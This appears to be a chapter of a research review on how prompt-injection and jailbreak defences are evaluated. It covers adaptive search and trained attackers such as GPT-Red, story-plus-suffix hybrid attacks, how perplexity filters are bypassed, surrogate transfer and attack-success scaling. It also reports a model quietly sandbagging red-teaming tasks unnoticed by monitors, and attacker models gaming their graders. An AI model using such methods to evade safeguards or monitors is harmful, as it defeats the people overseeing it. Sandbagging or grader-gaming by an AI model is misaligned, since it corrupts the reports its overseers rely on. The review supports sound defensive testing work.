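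Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required, so reminding the model of the user's task does not counter it. The third defence, RPO, adds optimised wording to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. The trained attacker succeeded against it in 98% of cases, and the gradient attack succeeded in 96%.

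Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. The trained attacker beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. The static attack succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore planted instructions, while the search succeeded 96% of the time.

The next four are filters, separate models that inspect text for attacks. The search got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor about 90% of the time or more, and past PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time. These attackers saw each filter's confidence score, which a real service would probably not show them.

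The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The trained attacker got past this check and still made the target do a different task, with over 80% accuracy.

The defence MELON is the clearest example of how an attack can be fitted to a defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the untrusted text, and MELON raises an alarm. A search that used no information about this design still succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a description of how MELON works, it soon wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

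Most of the evidence on the defences against prompt injection comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools such as email and encounters an instruction planted to divert it. The table gives the share of 80 scenarios in which an attack succeeded, with up to 800 search queries per scenario. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

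| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
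| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini is zero in every row, including the row with no defence. A developer who used that attack to test a new defence on that model would have reported perfect security even if the defence did nothing.

In the table, the static attack's 1% success rate against Spotlighting comes from running the defence on top of Meta-SecAlign, where the search reached 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack already worked 28% of the time. The rates above 95% don't hold for every model, since the search succeeded in fewer than half the scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

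These figures are not reliable enough to rank the defences. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded more often with the Protect AI filter (81%) than with no defence (75%), yet the filter is unlikely to have helped the attacker. The search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs. The team also left some tasks out of the Protect AI figures. PIGuard's advantage is probably real, because it is larger and appears on all four models tested, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place.

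On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians don't measure the full effort of an attack, because they exclude the scenarios where the search never succeeded and the work of building it.

### The crowd and the individual

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections on a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful injection on each challenge won $200. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants that defences protected some of the models. Participants could therefore adapt to the agent's responses but could not study how the defences were designed, and they still beat every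 challenge.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated tests. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the participants collectively in 100%. "Collectively" means that a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Suppose $n$ people try a scenario independently and each has a chance $p$ of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

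If 200 people each have a 2% chance of succeeding on a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%, so a crowd can score close to 100% even if nearly everyone in it fails. Real participants differ in skill, which changes the numbers, but pooling their results still gives the crowd many chances on each scenario, while the search had one run.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The best person's lead over the search was about two scenarios, and people didn't put the same effort into each scenario, so this is weak evidence that a skilled individual beats the search. The results are still good evidence that the search missed some attacks, because somebody found them.

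The results differ again when counted by submission. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro behind MELON, 0.0% of submissions worked, after rounding. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% worked with it. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the model. Participants who had found a working injection had a reason to keep resubmitting shorter versions of it, so the success rate partly reflects the prize incentives.

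The pooled figure fits a threat model with many attackers who can share what they find, but the individual scores fit better if the attacker is one person working alone.

### Adaptation or just more attempts?

The static attack got one try per scenario, while the search got up to 800. An attacker with that many tries might do as well without learning from its failures. The figures from Nasr and colleagues don't show whether this is true, but a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, addresses the question.

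*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) has language models attack each other in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to get a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password, and in another it argues that a rejected conference paper should be accepted. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and has access to the history of earlier rounds, while the defender starts each round without it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 battles in all.

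In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini, so a tester who stopped after one message would have judged all three models almost perfectly secure. Over 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures in their conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Jain and colleagues separated the effect of learning from that of repeated attempts by giving some attackers in three of the scenarios 15 attempts with no memory of earlier ones. Those attackers won 0 of 36 battles. Attackers with 15 attempts and full memory won 13 of 36, or 11 excluding two doubtful successes in which the defender approved code that the attacker had actually repaired. The sample is small, but a gap that size is very unlikely to be chance, so most of the advantage in these scenarios came from learning.

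In another experiment, the researchers recorded the attacker's messages from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The recordings worked in 67% of trials against the model that had originally lost, but in 12% against the other two models. This helps explain why static test sets go out of date. They mostly contain attacks fitted to other models, so we should expect those attacks to have low success against a new model even if it is no more secure.

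The results also depend on which model attacks. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. Some of that difference may come from models refusing to attack, a limitation that Jain and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor who uses an AI attacker should therefore name the model.

A change to the prompt did help in some of these scenarios. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text, which cut the attack success rate across six scenarios from 41% to 26%. Successful attacks using false claims of authority in the paper-review scenario fell from 13 of 45 to none, but the password leaked as often as before (18 of 45).

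### Replies and later defences

The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) still reports 1.9% success for static attacks on AgentDojo, but it acknowledges that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and cites Nasr and colleagues among the evidence. The paper's own gradient attack succeeded 47% of the time on a different benchmark.

Some of the same researchers then built a defence that holds up much better, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Meta-SecAlign had trained on simple, fixed injections. *SecPO* searches for strong injections against the model during training, trying up to 240 candidates per example, and trains on the best ones. This resembles the approach behind the two image defences that survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks in 2018. *SecPO* also changes the training objective, which in Meta-SecAlign had kept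 the model close to its undefended original. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task, the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO model and 78.8% against the same base model trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe.

That 8.8% deserves more trust than the old 2% because the attacker was responding to the defended model, but it still covers only known attacks. If researchers test every new defence only against the 2025 search, they will be reusing an old attack, as Tramèr and colleagues found in image research. Chawin Sitawarin, who built that search, also worked on SecPO, which makes a careless test less likely. The team also tried two other adaptive attacks, and the worst result across the three was 13.3%. They have released the model, so others can try to find stronger attacks.

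A weak adaptive attack can be as misleading as a static one. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign on a benchmark of planted instructions. A set of static attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, a basic adaptive attack only 5.5%, and a trained attacker 94.0%. Against their own defence, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time. On AgentDojo, where they used a static attack, the success rates against the two defences were nearly the same, at 5.5% and 4.7%.

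Adaptive tests also take a lot of resources, so they tend to be small. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a defence tested with six adaptive attacks, but on only 40 cases.

All of these defences depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not work against such defences. They note that this approach suits only some tasks. Related systems use fixed rules to limit which actions an agent may take, whatever the model outputs. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that most published results for these systems come from static tests. They tested one of the systems, Progent,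 with a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The adaptive attack used a single template and no automated search, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine set-ups for protecting secrets that were attacked over hundreds of rounds. Only one withstood the attacks. It used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. An attacker's prompts can't change the rules such code applies. But the developer has to specify what must not get out, which is easy for a password and much harder for the ending of a novel.

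Few of these targets resemble a complete commercial service, which has a well-trained model, several filters, and staff who close suspicious accounts. The models, at least, have improved. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks reused from a public red-teaming contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team then had 16 AI agents search together and share notes, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the agents broke Argon itself, the most robust model tested, in 34 scenarios. When weaker Gemini models attacked and only the first 150 attempts counted, Argon resisted almost every attack.

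Those tests ran without Google's external filters, and the injected instructions were for harmless actions, which look less suspicious than harmful ones. In a separate test on AgentDojo, the team attacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial API with its external defences on. A ready-made adaptive attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and the team's own search succeeded in 6 within 25 queries.

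## Hybrid attacks and trained attacker models

Andriushchenko and colleagues' hand-written template failed on every request to Llama-2-Chat-7B until they added a suffix found by random search. An attack that combines methods like this is called a hybrid attack, but the term can refer to several kinds of attack that need different access.

A hybrid attack can combine a human-written framing with a search over tokens. The framing, such as a story or a role for the model to play, disguises the purpose of the request and requires only chat access. The search finds tokens that make a compliant answer more likely, and requires gradients or at least token probabilities. "Hybrid" can also mean an attack that someone develops on an open model, called a surrogate, and then uses on a closed one. The surrogate provides gradients and unlimited practice, so the attacker needs only ordinary queries to the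 closed model. In a third kind of hybrid attack, people direct an automated search, as experts did in tests by the research organisation FAR.AI. The people choose strategies and notice when the search is stuck, while the program tries far more variants than anyone could type. This approach also requires only queries.

### Joining a story to a suffix

*EnJa* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to automate the combination of framing and token search. Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak refusal training, first rewrites the harmful request to make its purpose less obvious. It then checks that the new version still asks for the same thing, because automated rewriting tends to drift off topic. The attack adds a hand-written passage that tells the target to ignore its restrictions and supplies the first words of its answer. An improved version of GCG then searches for a 20-token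 suffix. Ordinary GCG rewards only a compliant opening, but Zhang and colleagues saw models begin to comply and then refuse, so their version also penalises refusals later in the answer.

On 50 harmful requests, EnJa succeeded 94% of the time against Llama-2-7B. GCG alone reached 64%, and two attacks that only rewrite the prompt, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, reached about 30%. The gain was similar on Llama-2-13B. On two Vicuna models, every attack worked at least 86% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues took the PAIR and GPTFuzzer figures from another benchmark instead of rerunning the attacks, so EnJa's margins over those two are rough. The four targets are also small models from 2023.

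When Zhang and colleagues removed the hand-written passage, success on Llama-2-7B fell from 94% to 44%, which is lower than GCG achieved alone. The benefit of combining a story with a suffix evidently depends on how they are joined. Much of the apparent gain from combining two automated methods came from a few sentences that a person wrote.

Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, added GCG tokens to PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each reply, and to WordGame, which replaces the giveaway words in a request with a guessing game. The targets were again small and open: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. According to the stricter of two automated graders, adding GCG to PAIR raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 58% to 92% but lowered it on Llama-2 from 31% to 24%. Adding it to WordGame made almost no difference on any model. The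 Llama-3 result is hard to interpret because the PAIR prompts came ready-made from an earlier project, while the hybrid attack ran a new search. Some of the improvement may come from adapting to the target rather than from GCG.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested their attacks against two defences. Gradient Cuff estimates how sharply a model's tendency to refuse changes around a given prompt, and JBShield checks the model's activations for signs of a jailbreak. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff stopped WordGame completely, but the version with GCG tokens succeeded 57% of the time. Without a defence, those tokens had raised WordGame's success rate by less than one percentage point. Adding them to PAIR raised its success rate from almost nothing to 37% against JBShield and from nothing to 58% against Gradient Cuff. JBShield blocked WordGame with or without the tokens.

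An auditor who compared the attacks only on an undefended model would have dropped the WordGame hybrid as pointless. This is a useful warning, but the evidence for it comes from one old model. On both Llama models, the defences stopped every attack, hybrid or not. The paper's abstract omits this and describes the hybrids as reliably getting through. Ahmed and colleagues also never tested GCG by itself, so they haven't shown a case where both parts fail alone but work in combination. They explain the Gradient Cuff result by saying that a model playing the guessing game shows little tendency to refuse. But this doesn't explain why Gradient Cuff caught plain WordGame, which uses the same game.

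### Passing two tests and failing the combination

A simple filter shows how a defence could pass two separate tests and fail when the attacks come together. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Ordinary prose scores low and GCG's strings of odd tokens score high, often above 1,000, so a filter can block anything over that threshold. Suppose a text has two parts, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and perplexities $P_1$ and $P_2$, and each part keeps its perplexity when they are joined. The perplexity of the whole is then given by

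$$\ln \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{n_1 \ln P_1 + n_2 \ln P_2}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

Someone uses 10 plain tokens, with a perplexity of 30, to ask the library's chatbot for an ending, then adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole message has a perplexity of about 1,440, so the filter blocks it. If the same suffix follows a 200-token story that also has a perplexity of 30, the total is about 51 and the filter lets it through. Testing bare suffixes would show that the filter blocks them, and testing stories alone might show that the model refuses them, but neither test would show what happens when the suffix follows a story. The developer can fix this filter by scoring short stretches of text separately, but someone has to test the combination to discover the problem.

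In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy checked part of this reasoning by auditing six defences. Developers had built or tested most of these defences against machine-made attacks such as GCG. The audit instead used 100 fluent prompts, collected from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Another defence, Erase-and-Check, deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks whether the remainder looks harmful. That works well if the attack is a suffix, but a role-play attack runs through the whole prompt, and attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time whether the defence deleted a tenth of the prompt or half of it. Three further defences make several altered copies of the prompt and take a majority vote on the answers. One of them, SmoothLLM, scrambles a few characters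 in each copy. This had pushed GCG's success rate below 1% in its developers' own tests, but a role-play story keeps its meaning despite a few typos. Across the six models, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with no defence and between 11% and 16% with each of these five defences.

Those averages are weaker evidence against the defences than they appear. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, so the defences could help only on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The measurements are also noisy. Gemma 4's failure rate rose from 0% to 5% behind the perplexity filter, even though a filter can't make a model more likely to answer. The audit's most striking figure, a rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, is one of 30 such comparisons and may also be partly noise.

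The results for longer conversations are much clearer. When the attacker spread a request over four messages, 42% of conversations ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused every attack made in a single message, was jailbroken in 76% of its four-message conversations. A monitor designed to catch this kind of gradual attack missed 88% of the successful attacks.

Pratap and colleagues used public prompts without fitting them to the defences and did not combine attack types. Their audit shows that a defence built for one kind of attack can miss another. The evidence that combined attacks can beat a defence that stops each of them alone comes mainly from tests on Vicuna. Auditors still need to consider combinations, because each one is a separate attack that the earlier tests did not include. There are soon too many to test them all, since six methods allow 57 combinations of two or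 more. It makes sense to start with pairs in which one method hides the features that would expose the other, as the story does for the suffix.

### Practising on an open model

An attacker who works on a surrogate model does nearly all the searching where the target's developer can't see it. Zhang and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B and then tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2024. They combined 10 rewritten prompts with 2 suffixes for each request, and at least one of the 20 combinations succeeded on 96% of the requests with GPT-3.5 and 56% with GPT-4. OpenAI would have seen 20 queries per request, but not the thousands of trial runs behind each suffix. A query limit in a threat model therefore doesn't limit the attacker's total search unless the threat model also rules out surrogates.

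Zhang and colleagues took these results to mean that token-level attacks work on closed models if a story conceals the intent. But they didn't report how well the stories worked without suffixes, so the suffixes may have contributed little.

Suffixes may not transfer well between models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a newer gradient method whose suffix, optimised on Vicuna-7B, worked on 82% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, and all of these targets are now old. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes hardly transferred even between a model and a copy of it with a small set of extra trained weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a successful suffix works by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful words. When the researchers moved GCG suffixes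 to a different model, the suffix's share of importance fell from 63% to 35%, and the harmful words regained their influence.

Attacks in ordinary language seem more likely to transfer, at least if the attacker picks the right surrogate. If the surrogate is too easy to break, weak prompts succeed and the search isn't pushed toward stronger ones. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts found on harder-to-break models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B) transferred much better to closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, than prompts found on easier targets. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which uses simulated conversations to prepare the target for a harmful request, found the same asymmetry among open models, where attacks that worked on weak models often failed on the largest one.

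An auditor should therefore name the surrogate as well as the target. If a transferred attack fails, the target may be robust, or the surrogate may have been too different from it. A successful transfer is easier to interpret, and it is particularly serious if the attack is universal. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that open models let attackers build universal jailbreaks for large closed models that they could not build through queries alone.

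### How GPT-Red works

EnJa and PAIR use an ordinary language model to write their attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained specifically to write attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) and a paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe the model. It mainly looks for prompt injections, and people can steer it with a few examples or general advice about strategy.

The attacker can change either one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a set of files that carry no special authority. It can't change the user's instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and it can query the defending model a limited number of times. Often it also receives the log-likelihoods of the defender's tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities discussed earlier. A real attacker planting text on a web page would normally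 have neither the log-likelihoods nor the user's message, but might plant text in several places at once.

Suppose the defender is an agent looking for book reviews, and GPT-Red may rewrite one of the pages it finds. A round of training goes like this:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defending model, the place where the attack will go, and a goal, such as getting the agent to send private data to an outside address.
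2. GPT-Red writes an attack and tests it. The software inserts the text into the page, lets the defender carry on from there, and shows GPT-Red what happened, along with scores from other models acting as judges.
3. GPT-Red revises the text and tests it again until it is satisfied or runs out of time. It then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model, for example by altering something that a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
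5. The defender meets the final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender pursues the planted goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

Nasr and colleagues used a trained attacker against a fixed defence. GPT-Red's defender also learns during training, so an attack that worked earlier may stop working, and GPT-Red then has to find another. Early versions trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each target.

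OpenAI's attackers also learned to exploit their automated graders, as the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained had done. In one exercise, the defender had instructions never to output Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such exploits as common, so a person has to check these attackers' successes by hand too.

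### How strong is it?

To train GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute as it did for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public competition that differed from its training tasks, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The gap has more than one cause. GPT-5.5, which had no special training in attack, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and considerably better when it could query. GPT-Red then beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, which is better evidence for the value of the training than the comparison with people. People did better than the automated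 search in Nasr and colleagues' competition, but that result was pooled, whereas the 13% figure is an average. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks that neither had seen in training. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled. GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This was also surrogate transfer, but the surrogate was a simulation of the whole system rather than an open model.

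OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the reported results vary widely by test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat, but on just under 4% in the competition scenarios, where the injection arrives through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) highlights this difference. On the hardest tests, which used scenarios held back from training and the strongest of GPT-Red's earlier attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. An audit summary that gave only the 0.05% figure would omit the failures most relevant to someone who lets the model read email.

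GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, after a correction for one grading error. But people wrote those attacks for older models, so this static test adds little evidence.

### Scale, blind spots and the attackers' own models

No outside auditor can match this amount of testing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Ahmed and colleagues used a little over 200 A100 hours for all their experiments, or roughly 3,500 times less. Human experts and outside testers also took part in the GPT-5.6 testing, and OpenAI says they will continue to do so.

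The evidence for GPT-Red's strength comes from OpenAI, which keeps the model internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparisons. The results from Jain and colleagues and from the Google DeepMind team independently support the general approach, but they don't show how well GPT-Red would do against another company's model.

More computing also doesn't guarantee better ideas, and small teams can still find major flaws. One of GPT-Red's most effective discoveries was text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats a planted instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. Another group, Ye and colleagues, found the same weakness at about the same time.

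Shared blind spots are a more serious worry. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models. If all of them miss some kind of attack, the attacker may never try it and the defender may never learn to resist it, however long they train. No study has tested this directly, but the indirect evidence is suggestive. Training against one defender narrowed the attacker's range, and people in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues broke scenarios that the automated search had missed. A direct test would compare similarly skilled attackers from inside and outside the target's model family to see which attacks each group misses.

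Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several messages, and jailbreaks for forbidden content. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, attacks over several messages got past models that had refused everything else. Those were open models from other developers, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 has the same weakness. Still, an outside team with a few weeks would probably learn more from testing attacks over several messages than from repeating single-message injections.

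A model attacker may also do poorly on purpose. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on tasks such as red-teaming and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. An auditor who relies on a model attacker should therefore include some targets with known weaknesses, to check that the attacker finds them.

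Keeping GPT-Red internal denies attackers that model, but they can use others. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues needed only an open 13-billion-parameter model to write their disguised requests. Given query access, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, found more attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human red-teamers had. These results come from researchers and don't measure what criminals are doing, but they suggest that an auditor should assume an attacker with a capable model, especially when the target is an older one. When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks against earlier GPT-5 models that it had not trained on, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often, so businesses that still use older models would be more exposed.

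## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

In the battles that Jain and colleagues ran, attackers almost never won in the first round but won far more often over 15 rounds. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. Researchers write ASR@N for the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

The simplest case is an attacker who asks the library's chatbot for the same ending again and again. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and no attempt affects another, the formula for a crowd of people trying once each applies here too. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

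$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A program can easily make that many attempts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, a program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a request and sends new versions until one works.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

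The requests in an audit vary in difficulty. Suppose models A and B both reveal novels' endings in 1% of attempts. Model A has a 1% chance of revealing any novel's ending on each attempt, while model B always reveals the endings of the same 1% of novels and no others. After 100 attempts on every novel, an attacker has about 63% of the endings from model A and only 1% from model B.

Most real models fall between these extremes. A model that scores 1% on one attempt can have any ASR@100 from 1% to 63%, and putting the average $p$ into the formula always gives the top of that range.

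The error can be large. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disguised 100 harmful requests as programming tasks and sent each one 100 times to the small open model Gemma-2-9B. They tested two defences. SAGE, which has the model assess the request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. LlamaGuard-3, a separate filter, stopped 95.6%. From these averages, the formula predicts that 100 attempts per request will break 18% of the requests behind SAGE and 99% of those behind LlamaGuard-3. The attacker actually broke 12% and 10%. LlamaGuard-3 let through far more attempts, but they were concentrated on a few requests.

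Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked at how this variation shapes the whole curve. They used best-of-N results on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, progress was much slower and followed a power law,

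$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b}.$$

When ASR is high, the left side is roughly the share of requests that the attacker hasn't broken yet, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by the same factor. The easy requests break early, and after that the average depends on how many very hard ones are left. Llama 3 8B, however, had no group of very hard requests, and its ASR rose faster than a power law until the attack had broken every request.

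The growth at large $N$ therefore depends on the requests that a small test measures least accurately. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar dependence in a minimal model, where the growth depends on whether the safest prompts are almost perfectly safe or still have some minimum chance of failure. If every request has at least a chance $c$ of breaking on each attempt, the share still unbroken after $N$ attempts is at most $(1-c)^N$, so it falls exponentially.

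### Forecasting from a small sample

Making 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so it would help to predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method for this called SABER. They give each request its own chance of success per attempt, $\theta$, and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Averaging the chance that all $N$ attempts fail over this distribution gives, for large $N$,

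$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The fraction doesn't depend on $N$, so $\alpha$ alone controls how fast the unbroken share falls.

To use this, an auditor makes $n$ attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The version of SABER that usually predicted best starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only the fitted $\alpha$:

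$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose an auditor breaks 70% of requests within 100 attempts and estimates $\alpha$ at 0.4. Ten times as many attempts should shrink the unbroken 30% by a factor of $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, to 12%. The forecast for ASR@1000 is therefore 88%.

The same formula can be solved for the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues call the result Budget@τ, the attempts per request that an attacker needs to reach a success rate of $\tau$:

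$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the example, Budget@95% is $100 \times 6^{2.5}$, or about 8,800 attempts. If $\alpha$ were 0.8, it would be about 940. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly for a given ASR@n. Budget@τ is easier to interpret than a success rate alone because it describes the effort an attack takes, although converting attempts into money requires further assumptions.

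Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests in 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each request in each combination to measure how the success rate actually grew. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6 points.

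A simpler method, which substitutes each request's observed success rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^N$, was off by 12.04 points on average. It wrongly treats any request with no successes so far as one that can never succeed. If a request has a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 will succeed.

There is less evidence for Budget@τ. Feng and colleagues report three cases with a target of 95%, all predicted from 200 attempts per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are good, but none is far above the 200 attempts already made. Forecasting 8,800 attempts from 100, as in the example above, is much more speculative.

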